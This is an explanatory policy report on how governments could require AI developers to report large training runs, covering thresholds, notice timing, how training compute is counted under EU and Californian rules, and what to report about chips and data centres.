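Developers' own safety policies offer a more definite basis for deciding which runs to report. An analysis of SB 53 for the California Assembly described amendments that would make developers state capability thresholds in their safety protocols and disclose when a model exceeded them. A government could build on this by requiring developers to report any run they expect to take a model past one of their own thresholds. However, a company could avoid reports by setting its thresholds high or by underestimating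 how capable a model will be.

Another possibility is to measure capability with a single number that developers already track during training. Pretraining loss, often expressed as "perplexity", measures how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower figure means a better model. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures and proposed that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on loss, until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Anthropic's chief science officer responded with that company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

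Both were discussing limits on training, but the measure could also trigger reports. Developers can forecast a large model's loss from smaller runs. A company that found a more efficient way to train would still have to report, because better methods lower the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quoted a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who thought perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

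Loss is also a flawed trigger for reporting. Kaplan noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a trigger based on it would miss a developer that greatly improved an old base model in post-training.

Developers could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, pointed out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". Such a model would be bad at predicting ordinary English, so its loss would be misleadingly high. Regulators would probably notice that trick, but subtler ones would be harder to spot.

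Loss also depends on the text used to measure it. OpenAI measured its models on a sample of its own code, which its competitors don't have. A government would need a common test set that every developer could use and none could train on. Until someone builds one, it seems more useful to have developers include loss in their reports than to use it to decide who must report.

### The developer's size or spending

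A company's revenue is much easier to establish than its next model's abilities. California's SB 53 uses revenue to decide which developers have the heavier duties. Legislators first added a revenue test of $100 million to spare smaller start-ups. They later raised the figure to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to a second analysis for the California Assembly. The test includes affiliates' revenue, so a developer can't avoid these duties by putting its research in a subsidiary with no sales.

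A training run depends on how much a company can spend, which its revenue may not reflect. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no product would fall below any revenue threshold, while a supermarket chain would exceed it without training any models. Revenue can therefore work only as a second test, alongside one related to AI.

Spending on training is a more relevant measure. SB 1047 would have applied to models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. For models made by fine-tuning an existing one, the text in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* set a lower cost threshold of $10 million. Developers would have calculated the cost using the average market price of cloud computing when fine-tuning began, so a company couldn't have reduced it by owning its chips or negotiating a discount.

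A cost test exempts larger training runs as hardware improves. If the price of computation halves, $100 million buys twice as much of it. SB 1047 would also have raised the dollar figure each year for inflation. A model had to meet both the bill's cost and compute tests to be covered, so a developer that reached 10²⁶ operations for $90 million would have been exempt.

Mulani and Whittlestone, by contrast, use "either, or", so a model that meets only one of the two tests is still included. This is the safer way to combine the tests for a duty meant to give early warning, although it produces more reports.

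### When the first notice is due

Mulani and Whittlestone proposed a month's notice before training and another month's notice before release. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider has two weeks to report a model, counted from the day the model meets the threshold or the day the provider knows that it will.

The second part of the EU rule matters because a provider knows from its own plan that a large run will cross the threshold, so the two weeks begin before it does. A 10²⁶ FLOP run on the 50,000-chip cluster will pass 10²⁵ FLOP on the sixth day. If the two weeks began only then, the Commission might not hear of the run until day 20, when a third of it is complete. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, providers should estimate the total compute before they begin the large pre-training run, and notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold.

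A provider that made its estimate just before training began could still wait until two weeks into the run to notify. If the run was only just above 10²⁵ FLOP, the same cluster would have finished pre-training eight days before the notice was due. Mulani and Whittlestone's proposal would prevent this because it sets the deadline a month before training starts.

A fixed notice period before training is hard to apply when plans change. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training, then decides to spend another 3 × 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning. This will take the model above the EU's threshold, but it's too late to give a month's notice because pre-training has already happened. The EU rule handles this well because its two-week period starts when the developer makes the decision. A government could combine the two approaches by requiring a month's notice of planned runs above the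 threshold, and requiring developers to report within two weeks of deciding to extend a smaller run beyond it.

The definition of a covered run also has to include the compute a developer intends to use. Under SB 53, as quoted on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, a person who has begun training a frontier model is a frontier developer if the person has used, "or intends to use", enough compute to meet the threshold. Without those words, a company could argue until the last days of a run that it hadn't yet crossed 10²⁶. Biden's order also covered runs that a company was only planning.

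It can be hard to say when a run starts, because developers sometimes continue pre-training an existing base model, so that several releases over a year or more descend from one original run. In a LessWrong comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov thought that OpenAI and Anthropic were probably both doing this. The Commission's guidelines treat later work by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, so one notification might cover a series of releases. If officials want to know about each substantial addition, they have to ask for updates as well as a first notice.

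### How efficiency gains erode a threshold

A fixed compute threshold corresponds to a higher level of capability over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute through better model designs, training methods and data.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's position on the scale, C, depends on its training compute, F, as follows:

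C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its methods. A comparison of larger and smaller models within three generations of Meta's Llama family gave an average k of 0.168. Meta had trained the models in each generation the same way but with different amounts of compute. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore match last year's capability with about a sixth of the compute, since e^(0.297/0.168) is about six.

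At that rate, the compute requirement falls tenfold every 1.29 years (log 10 ÷ log 6). A capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 10²⁵ in a little over 15 months and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The three Llama generations gave central estimates of fivefold, fourfold and twentyfold a year, and the full range ran from no improvement to fiftyfold. The tenfold fall would take 20 months at the fourfold rate and nine months at the twentyfold rate. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the highest estimate, which came from Llama 3.1, but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also assumed that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large runs, because they lacked the data to check.

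More recent evidence suggests that sixfold may be an underestimate. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the loss figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Efficiency isn't necessarily improving seven times faster, since developers can also reduce loss by using more compute, but better methods probably contributed.

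On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had already trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used considerably less. According to the discussion on backslashN's page, Anthropic confirmed that the figure includes post-training.

The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Nesov observed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ without contradicting the statement. Even so, if Biden's order had still been in force with its original threshold, Anthropic could have trained several frontier models in 2026 without having to report the runs. Under SB 53, one model above the threshold would make Anthropic a frontier developer, but the law requires transparency reports only for models above it.

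According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned the same day that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss some highly capable models, and said reliance on it was why the Hugging Face hack fell outside regulation.

Anthropic's own figures support the general warning, but the example is less clear. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that California considered the hack to be below SB 53's "reporting threshold", which could refer to harm rather than compute. The National Law Review puts the law's standard for catastrophic harm at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. No reported harm from the hack came close to that, so a lower compute threshold might have made no difference.

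### Lowering or updating the threshold

Anthropic called a threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended lowering it to 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do, though it can't see their data. Anthropic deserves some credit for sincerity in asking for a rule that would probably burden it more.

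On Ho and colleagues' central estimate, however, a tenfold cut in the threshold restores the old coverage for only about 15 months. To keep up, legislators would have to halve it every four or five months. The threshold would soon fall to levels of compute that many organisations can afford, since 500 chips running for 58 days are enough for 10²⁴ FLOP.

The law firm Orrick, by contrast, warned in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that more models could cross SB 53's threshold as computing improves and investment continues, bringing more developers under the law. Belfield wrote that governments intended thresholds to rise over time so that they would affect only a few frontier systems.

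Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If it is meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, it has to fall as that ability takes less compute to achieve. If it is meant to catch only the leading few models, it should follow the amount of compute their developers use, which has generally gone up.

Training-run reports mainly serve the second purpose. If officials receive a report on the first model with a new ability, they don't need the same warning from every company that reproduces that ability 15 months later. Erosion of the compute threshold therefore weakens a reporting duty most when the leading company is itself efficient enough to stay below the threshold, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that this has happened. Belfield had assumed that progress would continue to depend substantially on compute, and acknowledged that the case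 for these proposals would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly.

Regular updates to the threshold would help if someone had the power to make them quickly. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect technical changes, such as algorithmic improvements. The Commission can do this without a new Act, although the European Parliament and member states can object.

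California's process is slower. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers it covered, but legislators removed that power. Instead, the Department of Technology will recommend changes to the Legislature every year, with its first report due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. At a sixfold annual gain, a threshold that was right at one report would be six times too high by the next, even if the Legislature acted at once. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defended the law's limited reach but accepted that the law's value would depend partly on whether the state kept its definition of "frontier" up to date.

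### Attaching the duty to the company

A government could instead require certain companies to report their main training runs, regardless of how much compute those runs take. A developer might qualify by spending more than a set amount on AI research, or by having trained one model above a compute threshold. It would then have to keep reporting even if better methods reduced the compute it needed. The recommendations announced in November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing at every stage, including training.

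The company would still need to know which runs to report. One option is a low floor, such as 10²⁵ FLOP, and another is a share of the company's compute. Belfield noted that the most capable systems take up a large fraction of a developer's computing power for months. If a developer had to report any run it expected to use more than a tenth of its training compute for the year, it could never have more than nine to report, and the test would adjust as methods improved. But the share test would work badly for a company that built its best models with a small part of its resources, so it would be sensible to keep the floor as well.

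Newcomers are harder to cover. A small company with an unusually efficient method might not meet any test of spending or past compute, so officials would learn of its model only when it was released. A capability trigger might apply to the model if the company knew what it could do, and the power to designate a model could bring it into the system later, but neither is certain to give any warning before training. This risk has to be weighed against the burden of requiring reports from hundreds of small developers, most of which would have nothing significant to report.

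The Commerce Department's 2024 estimate suggests that a low reporting threshold would cost large companies little. Independent audits and pre-release tests are much more expensive, so there is a stronger case for limiting them to the most advanced models. A legislature could require large developers to report training runs above 10²⁵ operations, and require audits and tests only above a higher threshold or when the finished model meets a capability test.

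## Working out how much compute a training run uses

A developer can estimate the compute for a training run from the model's size and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and how long they run. Both methods involve multiplying a few numbers, and the developer can use planned figures to make the estimate before training starts. Deciding which work to include in the total is harder.

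### Counting from the model

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A dense model uses all its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, for every token. For such a model, the usual formula is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

The 6 is the number of operations the chips perform per parameter for each token. To run a token through the model (the forward pass), they multiply each parameter by an input and add the result to a running total, which takes two operations. To find out how to reduce the error (the backward pass), they use four more per parameter, two to work out how that parameter affected the error and two to pass the error back to the previous layer.

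For example, pre-training a dense model with 4 × 10¹¹ (400 billion) parameters on 3 × 10¹³ (30 trillion) tokens uses 6 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹³ = 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

D, the number of training tokens, counts a token each time the model trains on it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model trained 164 times on the same 61 billion tokens, which makes D about 10 trillion.

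A "mixture of experts" model contains many specialised sections and sends each token through only a few of them, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, explains that P should then include only the active parameters. A model with two trillion parameters that used 400 billion of them per token would need the same 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP as the example run. A developer that put all two trillion into the formula would get a figure five times too high.

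The formula also leaves out most of the computation for attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others in the same text, and this computation grows with the length of the text. The Commission accepts the formula for "large" dense models, meaning those with far more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. This condition looks like a mistake, because even a model with a billion parameters would meet it for any text well short of 12 billion tokens. The 2020 scaling laws paper the Commission cites applied the test to the model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside the model, which is typically only in the thousands. A developer that trains mainly on very long texts should therefore do the fuller calculation.

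### Counting from the hardware

The hardware formula is:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is each chip's theoretical peak speed in FLOP/s, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak the run achieves. Chips fall well short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data to move through memory and for other calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues give a typical utilisation range of 20% to 60% for language models.

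Suppose the developer of the example run has 25,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, and achieves 40% utilisation. Together the chips sustain 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, so they need 7.2 million seconds to do 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 2,000 hours, or about 83 days. Multiplying the number of chips by the hours gives 50 million chip-hours.

If the developer adds or removes chips partway through, it calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results. If it uses several types of chip at once, the Commission tells it to average their peak speeds, weighted by the number of each.

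Experts disagree about which method is better for reporting. In its *Issue Brief* on measuring compute, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, describes the model-based method as more precise and often preferable. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators because it is simple, works for any training technique, and doesn't require the developer to reveal the model's size or the amount of training data.

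The hardware method can't count compute used on other companies' machines, because the developer has no chip records for it. This includes the compute used to generate training data bought from a competitor's model. The method also can't easily separate two jobs that share the same chips. The Commission lets developers choose either method. A large developer should have the figures for both, so it could easily report both, and officials could then compare them.

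### A published case: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model it released in 2024, for outsiders to try both methods. According to Meta's paper, the model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model-based formula gives 6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the figure in the paper.

Erben and colleagues compared this with a more detailed calculation that allowed for attention and text length, which came to 4.06 × 10²⁵, only 6 or 7% more. Most of the training texts were about 8,000 tokens long, and only about 5% of training used texts of 131,000 tokens.

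For the hardware method, Meta's model card reports 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. The paper reports a cluster of up to 16,384 chips and utilisation between 38% and 43%, depending on how Meta arranged the work. The H100's peak speed for 16-bit numbers, the format Meta used, is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At 41% utilisation:

30.84 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

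The hardware estimate is nearly a fifth above the simple estimate and 11% above the detailed one. Idle time could explain much of the gap. Meta measured utilisation while the chips were training, but some of the chip-hours were probably lost to failures and restarts, since the paper reports effective training time of just over 90%. If a tenth of the hours produced no training, the hardware estimate falls to 4.05 × 10²⁵, almost the same as the detailed estimate. That match is partly luck, because the model card doesn't break the hours down by stage of training.

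The two methods usually agree less closely than this. Erben and colleagues found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models whose developers had published enough information.

### What belongs in the total

The Commission counts only the compute that directly updates a model's parameters when deciding whether the model is general-purpose. For the systemic-risk threshold, it uses a broader cumulative count of all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's advice is shorter and leaves several of the hardest cases open.

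| Use of compute | European Commission, cumulative count | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Include, under the general rule | No specific advice |
| Generating synthetic data | Include, unless the data is public | No advice |
| Training a "teacher" model for distillation | Leave out | No advice |
| Discarded experiments | Leave out | Leave out |
| Testing and red teaming | Leave out | No advice |
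| Repeating calculations to save memory | Leave out | Leave out |
| Combining several models | Include the training of the combined weights | Include all of it if the developer trains them further together |
| Tolerance | 30% error in the estimate | Approximations that change the total by under 5% |

The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has promised to review them when necessary and warned that the list of exclusions may change. In spring 2026 the Commission's overview page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, mentioned no revision.

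### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers and the developer trains it on the results. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, because it needs only the forward pass, while training takes six. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of equal length and the developer trains it on the best ten. Writing then takes 200 operations for every 60 that training takes, which is more than three-quarters of the compute.

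Suppose the developer of the example run follows pre-training with 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of post-training. The total rises from 7.2 × 10²⁵ to 1.04 × 10²⁶, just above the threshold used in California and New York. If 2.4 × 10²⁵ of the post-training FLOP went on writing answers, whether the developer had a legal duty would depend on whether that compute counted. Counting only the model updates from post-training would reduce the total to 8.0 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold.

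The Commission's general rule supports the higher total. California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning, but without similarly detailed rules, a developer might still dispute the total.

Counting only the compute used to update a model can miss nearly all of the compute used in training. Google DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero in 2017 to play the board game Go by having it play against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that searching for each move took 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on that move took 10¹¹ FLOP, so the search accounted for more than 99% of the total. They would include the search because the games depended on how well the program played at that point and would have been much less useful for training another model.

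Even a complete compute total can be a poor guide to a model's capability. Epoch AI points out that if post-training keeps improving models more per operation than pre-training does, the sum of their compute will become steadily less informative. A government could ask developers to report the two figures separately, which would give officials more information than the sum and take developers almost no extra work.

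### Synthetic data and distillation

Synthetic data is text or other material that an AI model produced. The Commission counts the compute used to generate it, even for samples the developer throws away. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps ten, it has to count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten.

This can use a lot of compute. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters generates 50 trillion tokens so that its developer can keep the best 5 trillion. At two operations per parameter per token, generating all 50 trillion takes 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than half the compute used for pre-training in the example run.

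Synthetic data that anyone can access is exempt, because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. This makes sense for pages collected from the web, but it also lets a developer reduce its compute count by publishing its own synthetic data. Few would want to, since their competitors could use the data too.

Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data if the data could be reused to train other models, whether or not it is public. They compare such data to text written by people, and note that an auditor would struggle to tell which model had produced a dataset. They also want to treat companies that generate their own data the same as those that buy it. But they acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count towards training compute, which makes their approach hard to adopt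 in Europe.

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher. It doesn't specifically address the compute used to run the teacher on the student's training data, but its general rule suggests that a developer should include it. Erben and colleagues reach the same answer when the student learns from the teacher's detailed predictions.

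Leaving out the teacher's training avoids counting the same compute again for every student, but a student's compute figure can then make it look much less capable than it is. This matters little if the developer has already reported the teacher. But EU law may not cover a teacher that a company keeps for internal use, so the company could sell a capable student that falls below the threshold without ever reporting either model.

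### Failed runs and merged models

The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum agree that developers needn't include discarded experiments in the total. The Commission reasons that these experiments improve the model only through what people learn from them. An abandoned run doesn't count if the developer starts again with new weights. If the developer instead resumes from a saved checkpoint, the compute used up to that checkpoint counts, because those weights become part of the final model.

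A developer that uses the hardware method has to subtract discarded work to avoid overreporting compute, because the cluster's chip-hours include time lost to every crash and abandoned branch.

Developers can also merge models, for example by averaging the weights of several versions. Erben and colleagues suggest counting the training that the versions share once, then adding the extra training that each received. If the developer of the example run split its post-training between two versions, using 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on each, each version would have a total of 8.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below 10²⁶. The merged model would have a total of 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

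The rules differ further when a developer builds a mixture of experts from existing models. In an example with ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each, Erben and colleagues would count only the compute of the largest one, 10²⁵ FLOP, because combining models doesn't necessarily produce new abilities. The Commission includes the compute used to produce weights that a developer reuses as a starting point, which seems to give 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues accept that their approach could let a developer hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. The Commission's rule is safer for a reporting duty, since an unnecessary report does less harm than a missing one.

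Some products contain several models that are never trained together, such as a chatbot and a safety filter. The Forum treats these as separate models, each with its own compute total.

### When another company modifies the model

The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model as the provider of the new version, with its own legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

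Suppose another company obtains the example run's model after pre-training, which used 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company would become a provider if it used more than 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify the model. If it did the same 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of post-training as in the earlier example, it would pass that level and have to notify the Commission. Its technical documentation would need to cover only the modification.

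The Commission set a relative limit because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on a billion new tokens takes 100 times as much compute as training one with four billion parameters on them, so the same change could exceed a fixed limit on the larger model but not on the smaller one.

If the modifying company does not know how much compute the original model used and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant EU threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. For the example run, this is about a seventh of the limit that would apply if the original developer had published its figure. Customers who modify a model can therefore face extra duties because its developer kept the compute figure secret.

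When it wrote the rule, the Commission expected few modifications to reach the one-third limit. A company that adapts a model with a modest amount of its own data would fall far short of it. But even a small modification can change what a model will do, so a government that wanted to know about such changes would need a different test.

### Permitted error

The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30%. The developer must also document its method and assumptions and report the estimate to two significant figures in its notification.

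An estimate within the permitted 30% error is precise enough for most frontier models under EU law. The example run is so far above the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP that an error of this size makes no difference. The error does matter for a developer that estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10²⁵. For this reason, the Commission tells developers whose estimates are below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute.

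Under the same tolerance, an official would not be able to see that the example run exceeded a 10²⁶ threshold. With post-training included, its total is 1.04 × 10²⁶, which rounds to 1.0 × 10²⁶ at two significant figures. The Frontier Model Forum's brief has a smaller tolerance, permitting approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, but leaving out 4% would still put the reported figure below the threshold, at 9.98 × 10²⁵.

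Erben and colleagues would go further and let a developer skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20% of total compute. They argue that thresholds are ten times apart, so errors of this size rarely matter. That is reasonable for most runs, but not for one that a company plans to finish just below a threshold. A government could reduce the problem by requiring a report whenever the estimate plus the permitted error exceeds the threshold.

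### Errors in the hardware figures

A small misunderstanding about a chip can cause an error much larger than 30%. The table shows how several common mistakes would change the pre-training figure for the example run, which should be 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| Using the chip's 8-bit peak speed for 16-bit training | 1.44 × 10²⁶ |
| Using a peak speed that assumes sparsity | 1.44 × 10²⁶ |
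| Making both of these mistakes | 2.88 × 10²⁶ |
| Including a full repeat of the forward pass to save memory | 9.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Guessing 20% utilisation | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Guessing 60% utilisation | 1.08 × 10²⁶ |

Chips calculate faster with shorter number formats. An H100 can do roughly twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. The Commission and the Forum count operations in every format equally, so the format affects the calculation only through the chip's peak speed. A developer has to use the peak speed for the format it trained in, and measure utilisation against that peak. If it switches format partway through, it should calculate each phase separately.

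Erben and colleagues suggest that very short number formats could also change the 6 in the model-based formula. For a design with one-bit weights, they reduce it to as little as 0.16, based on how much less energy the chips would use. But under the Commission's rule, a developer should count each operation in full, however little energy it uses.

**Sparsity.** Some chips can skip part of the work if half the values in each small block are zero, which doubles their theoretical peak speed. Manufacturers often advertise this higher speed. Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 lists about 1,979 trillion operations a second for 16-bit numbers with sparsity, twice the 989 trillion that applies to ordinary training. Using the 8-bit figure with sparsity, about 3,958 trillion, for Llama 3.1 405B would give 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, four times the proper hardware estimate and well above a threshold that the model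 never reached.

Outsiders usually have to guess utilisation because developers seldom publish it. Epoch AI's analysis of what drives the growth of training compute had utilisation estimates for only 22 of the models in its sample. Utilisation typically ranges from 20% to 60%, so a compute estimate that relies on a guess can be wrong by a factor of three even when the chip count and training time are exactly right.

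The developer can measure utilisation, but the word has more than one meaning. Monitoring software often reports the share of time that a chip is busy, which can be close to 100% while the chip runs far below its peak speed. A developer that put a busy-time figure of 95% into the formula for the example run would get 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Officials should therefore ask what share of peak speed the chips achieved and how the developer measured it.

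One common way to measure utilisation is to multiply the tokens processed each second by 6 × P and divide by the combined peak speed of the chips. In the example run, the cluster processes about 4.2 million tokens a second, which gives a utilisation of 40%. If the developer then puts that 40% into the hardware formula, it will get the same answer as the model-based formula, including any error from P, so the agreement doesn't confirm either estimate. For an independent check, the utilisation figure has to come from the chips' performance counters.

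An example in the Commission's own annex shows how easily the hardware method can mislead. For a language model with one billion parameters that used 370,000 H100 chip-hours, the Commission assumed 50% utilisation and calculated 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the model-based formula, that much compute would mean about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as for any other model in the annex. Even at 20% utilisation, the figure would be 43 trillion. More likely, some of the chip-hours went on other work, such as running a larger teacher model, which the simple formula doesn't include.

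## Describing the chips, the data centre and its location

Governments can use a compute figure to judge how big a training run is, but not to find out where it takes place, who owns the machines or who else could use them. Proposals for training-run reports therefore also include questions about the hardware.

In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) drew up a list of information to be shared by 16 companies. These companies had made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, promising to assess risks before and during training and to share with governments details they couldn't publish. The table compares this list with two earlier ones. All three are suggestions, not legal requirements.

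| Field | UK government | Mulani and Whittlestone | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for the run | Maximum planned | Amount used, and chip-hours | Expected amount |
| Number and type of chips | No | Yes | No |
| Networking | No | Yes | No |
| Physical location | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owner of the cluster | No | No | Yes |
| Compute provider | Yes | Yes | No |
| Total capacity of the cluster | No | No | Yes |
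| Energy | No | Amount used, in a footnote | Main source |

The difference between maximum and expected compute can matter. A developer that expects to use 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP but has budgeted for 1.2 × 10²⁶ would be below a 10²⁶ threshold on the first figure and above it on the second. A form could easily ask for both figures.

### Chips and networking

The number of chips means little without the type. The example run uses 25,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, close to that of Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's older A100, which Mulani and Whittlestone used as their example, peaks at about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At the same utilisation, 25,000 A100s would take almost nine months to do what the newer chips do in 83 days.

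An official who knows the number and type of chips can look up their peak speed and calculate the cluster's total capacity, a figure Belfield asked for directly. Total capacity alone doesn't identify the chips, because 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s could come from 25,000 of the newer chips or 80,000 A100s. A government needs the chip details to know, for instance, whether its export controls are working.

Chips that train one model together have to exchange results constantly, so the links between them determine which chips can take part. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, point out that knowing whether two machines can communicate helps show whether they could be working on the same job. If a report left out these links, an official might mistake five unconnected groups of 5,000 chips for a cluster that could train a frontier model. A useful report would give the speed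 of the links between machines and, if the developer uses more than one building, between buildings.

### Location, ownership, capacity and energy

Officials can use the location to determine which country's courts and inspectors have authority over the machines, and which security agency might have to protect them. Belfield also thought this field could reassure governments that nobody was conducting a frontier run without their knowledge. It can do so only if every developer reports, because officials can't learn about other sites from one company's address.

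Belfield asked for the owner so that officials would know which company was accountable and could answer further questions. The other two lists include the provider, which may be a different company. One firm might own the building, a second might own the chips, and the developer might rent the chips from a third. A form with only an "owner" field could produce any of these three names, so it should have separate fields for the building's owner, the chips' owner and the chips' operator.

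The site's total capacity shows how much more computing could be done there. If the developer of the example run rents 25,000 chips in a cluster of 100,000, it might be able to quadruple the run's speed without moving to another site. An official who knew only how many chips the developer rented wouldn't know the run could be expanded this way.

The energy field is mainly about the climate. If each chip in the example run draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the cluster draws 35 megawatts and uses 70 gigawatt-hours over the 2,000 hours of pre-training. A gas plant that emits 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour would emit about 28,000 tonnes to power the run, whereas a nuclear plant would emit very little. Officials need both the amount of energy and its source for this estimate, but Mulani and Whittlestone suggested reporting only the amount,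 and Belfield only the source. Belfield hoped that comparisons between companies would encourage them to cut emissions. Energy use can also help officials check a reported compute figure.

### Reporting clusters that aren't training a model

A government can also require companies to report their large clusters, even those used only to answer customers' questions and not to train models. Officials would then have a list of the places where a frontier run could happen, and could ask about any large cluster for which they had received no training-run report. They might also get earlier warning, because someone has to build a cluster before anyone can train on it.

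Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, imposed a duty of this kind by requiring reports on large computing clusters. The order (Federal Register, 2023) defined which clusters were large enough to report, and the Commerce Department's proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) would have changed that definition.

| | Order of 2023 | Proposed rule of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical peak speed | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰, without sparsity |
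| Network speed | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Site | A single data centre | No such condition |

Both versions covered machines that were "transitively connected", meaning that each could reach the others over fast links, directly or through other machines. The higher network speed would have excluded some clusters, such as one with links of 200 gigabits per second. Removing the single-data-centre condition would have brought others in. For example, a company with 60,000 of the example run's chips at each of two sites would have had two clusters under the order, both too small to report. Under the proposed rule, it could have had one reportable cluster if the link between the sites was fast enough. But the rule still referred to "data center networking", so the company might have argued that a link between separate sites didn't count.

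The rule also closed two loopholes in how companies measured speed. They couldn't use the doubled speeds that manufacturers advertise for sparse calculations, and they had to count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, so they couldn't halve their reported capacity by counting the pair as one.

It didn't specify a number format, though, which could have caused disputes. A cluster of 60,000 H100s peaks at about 5.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1.2 × 10²⁰ with 8-bit numbers. Developers can do some training in 8-bit formats, so the company could have argued for either figure.

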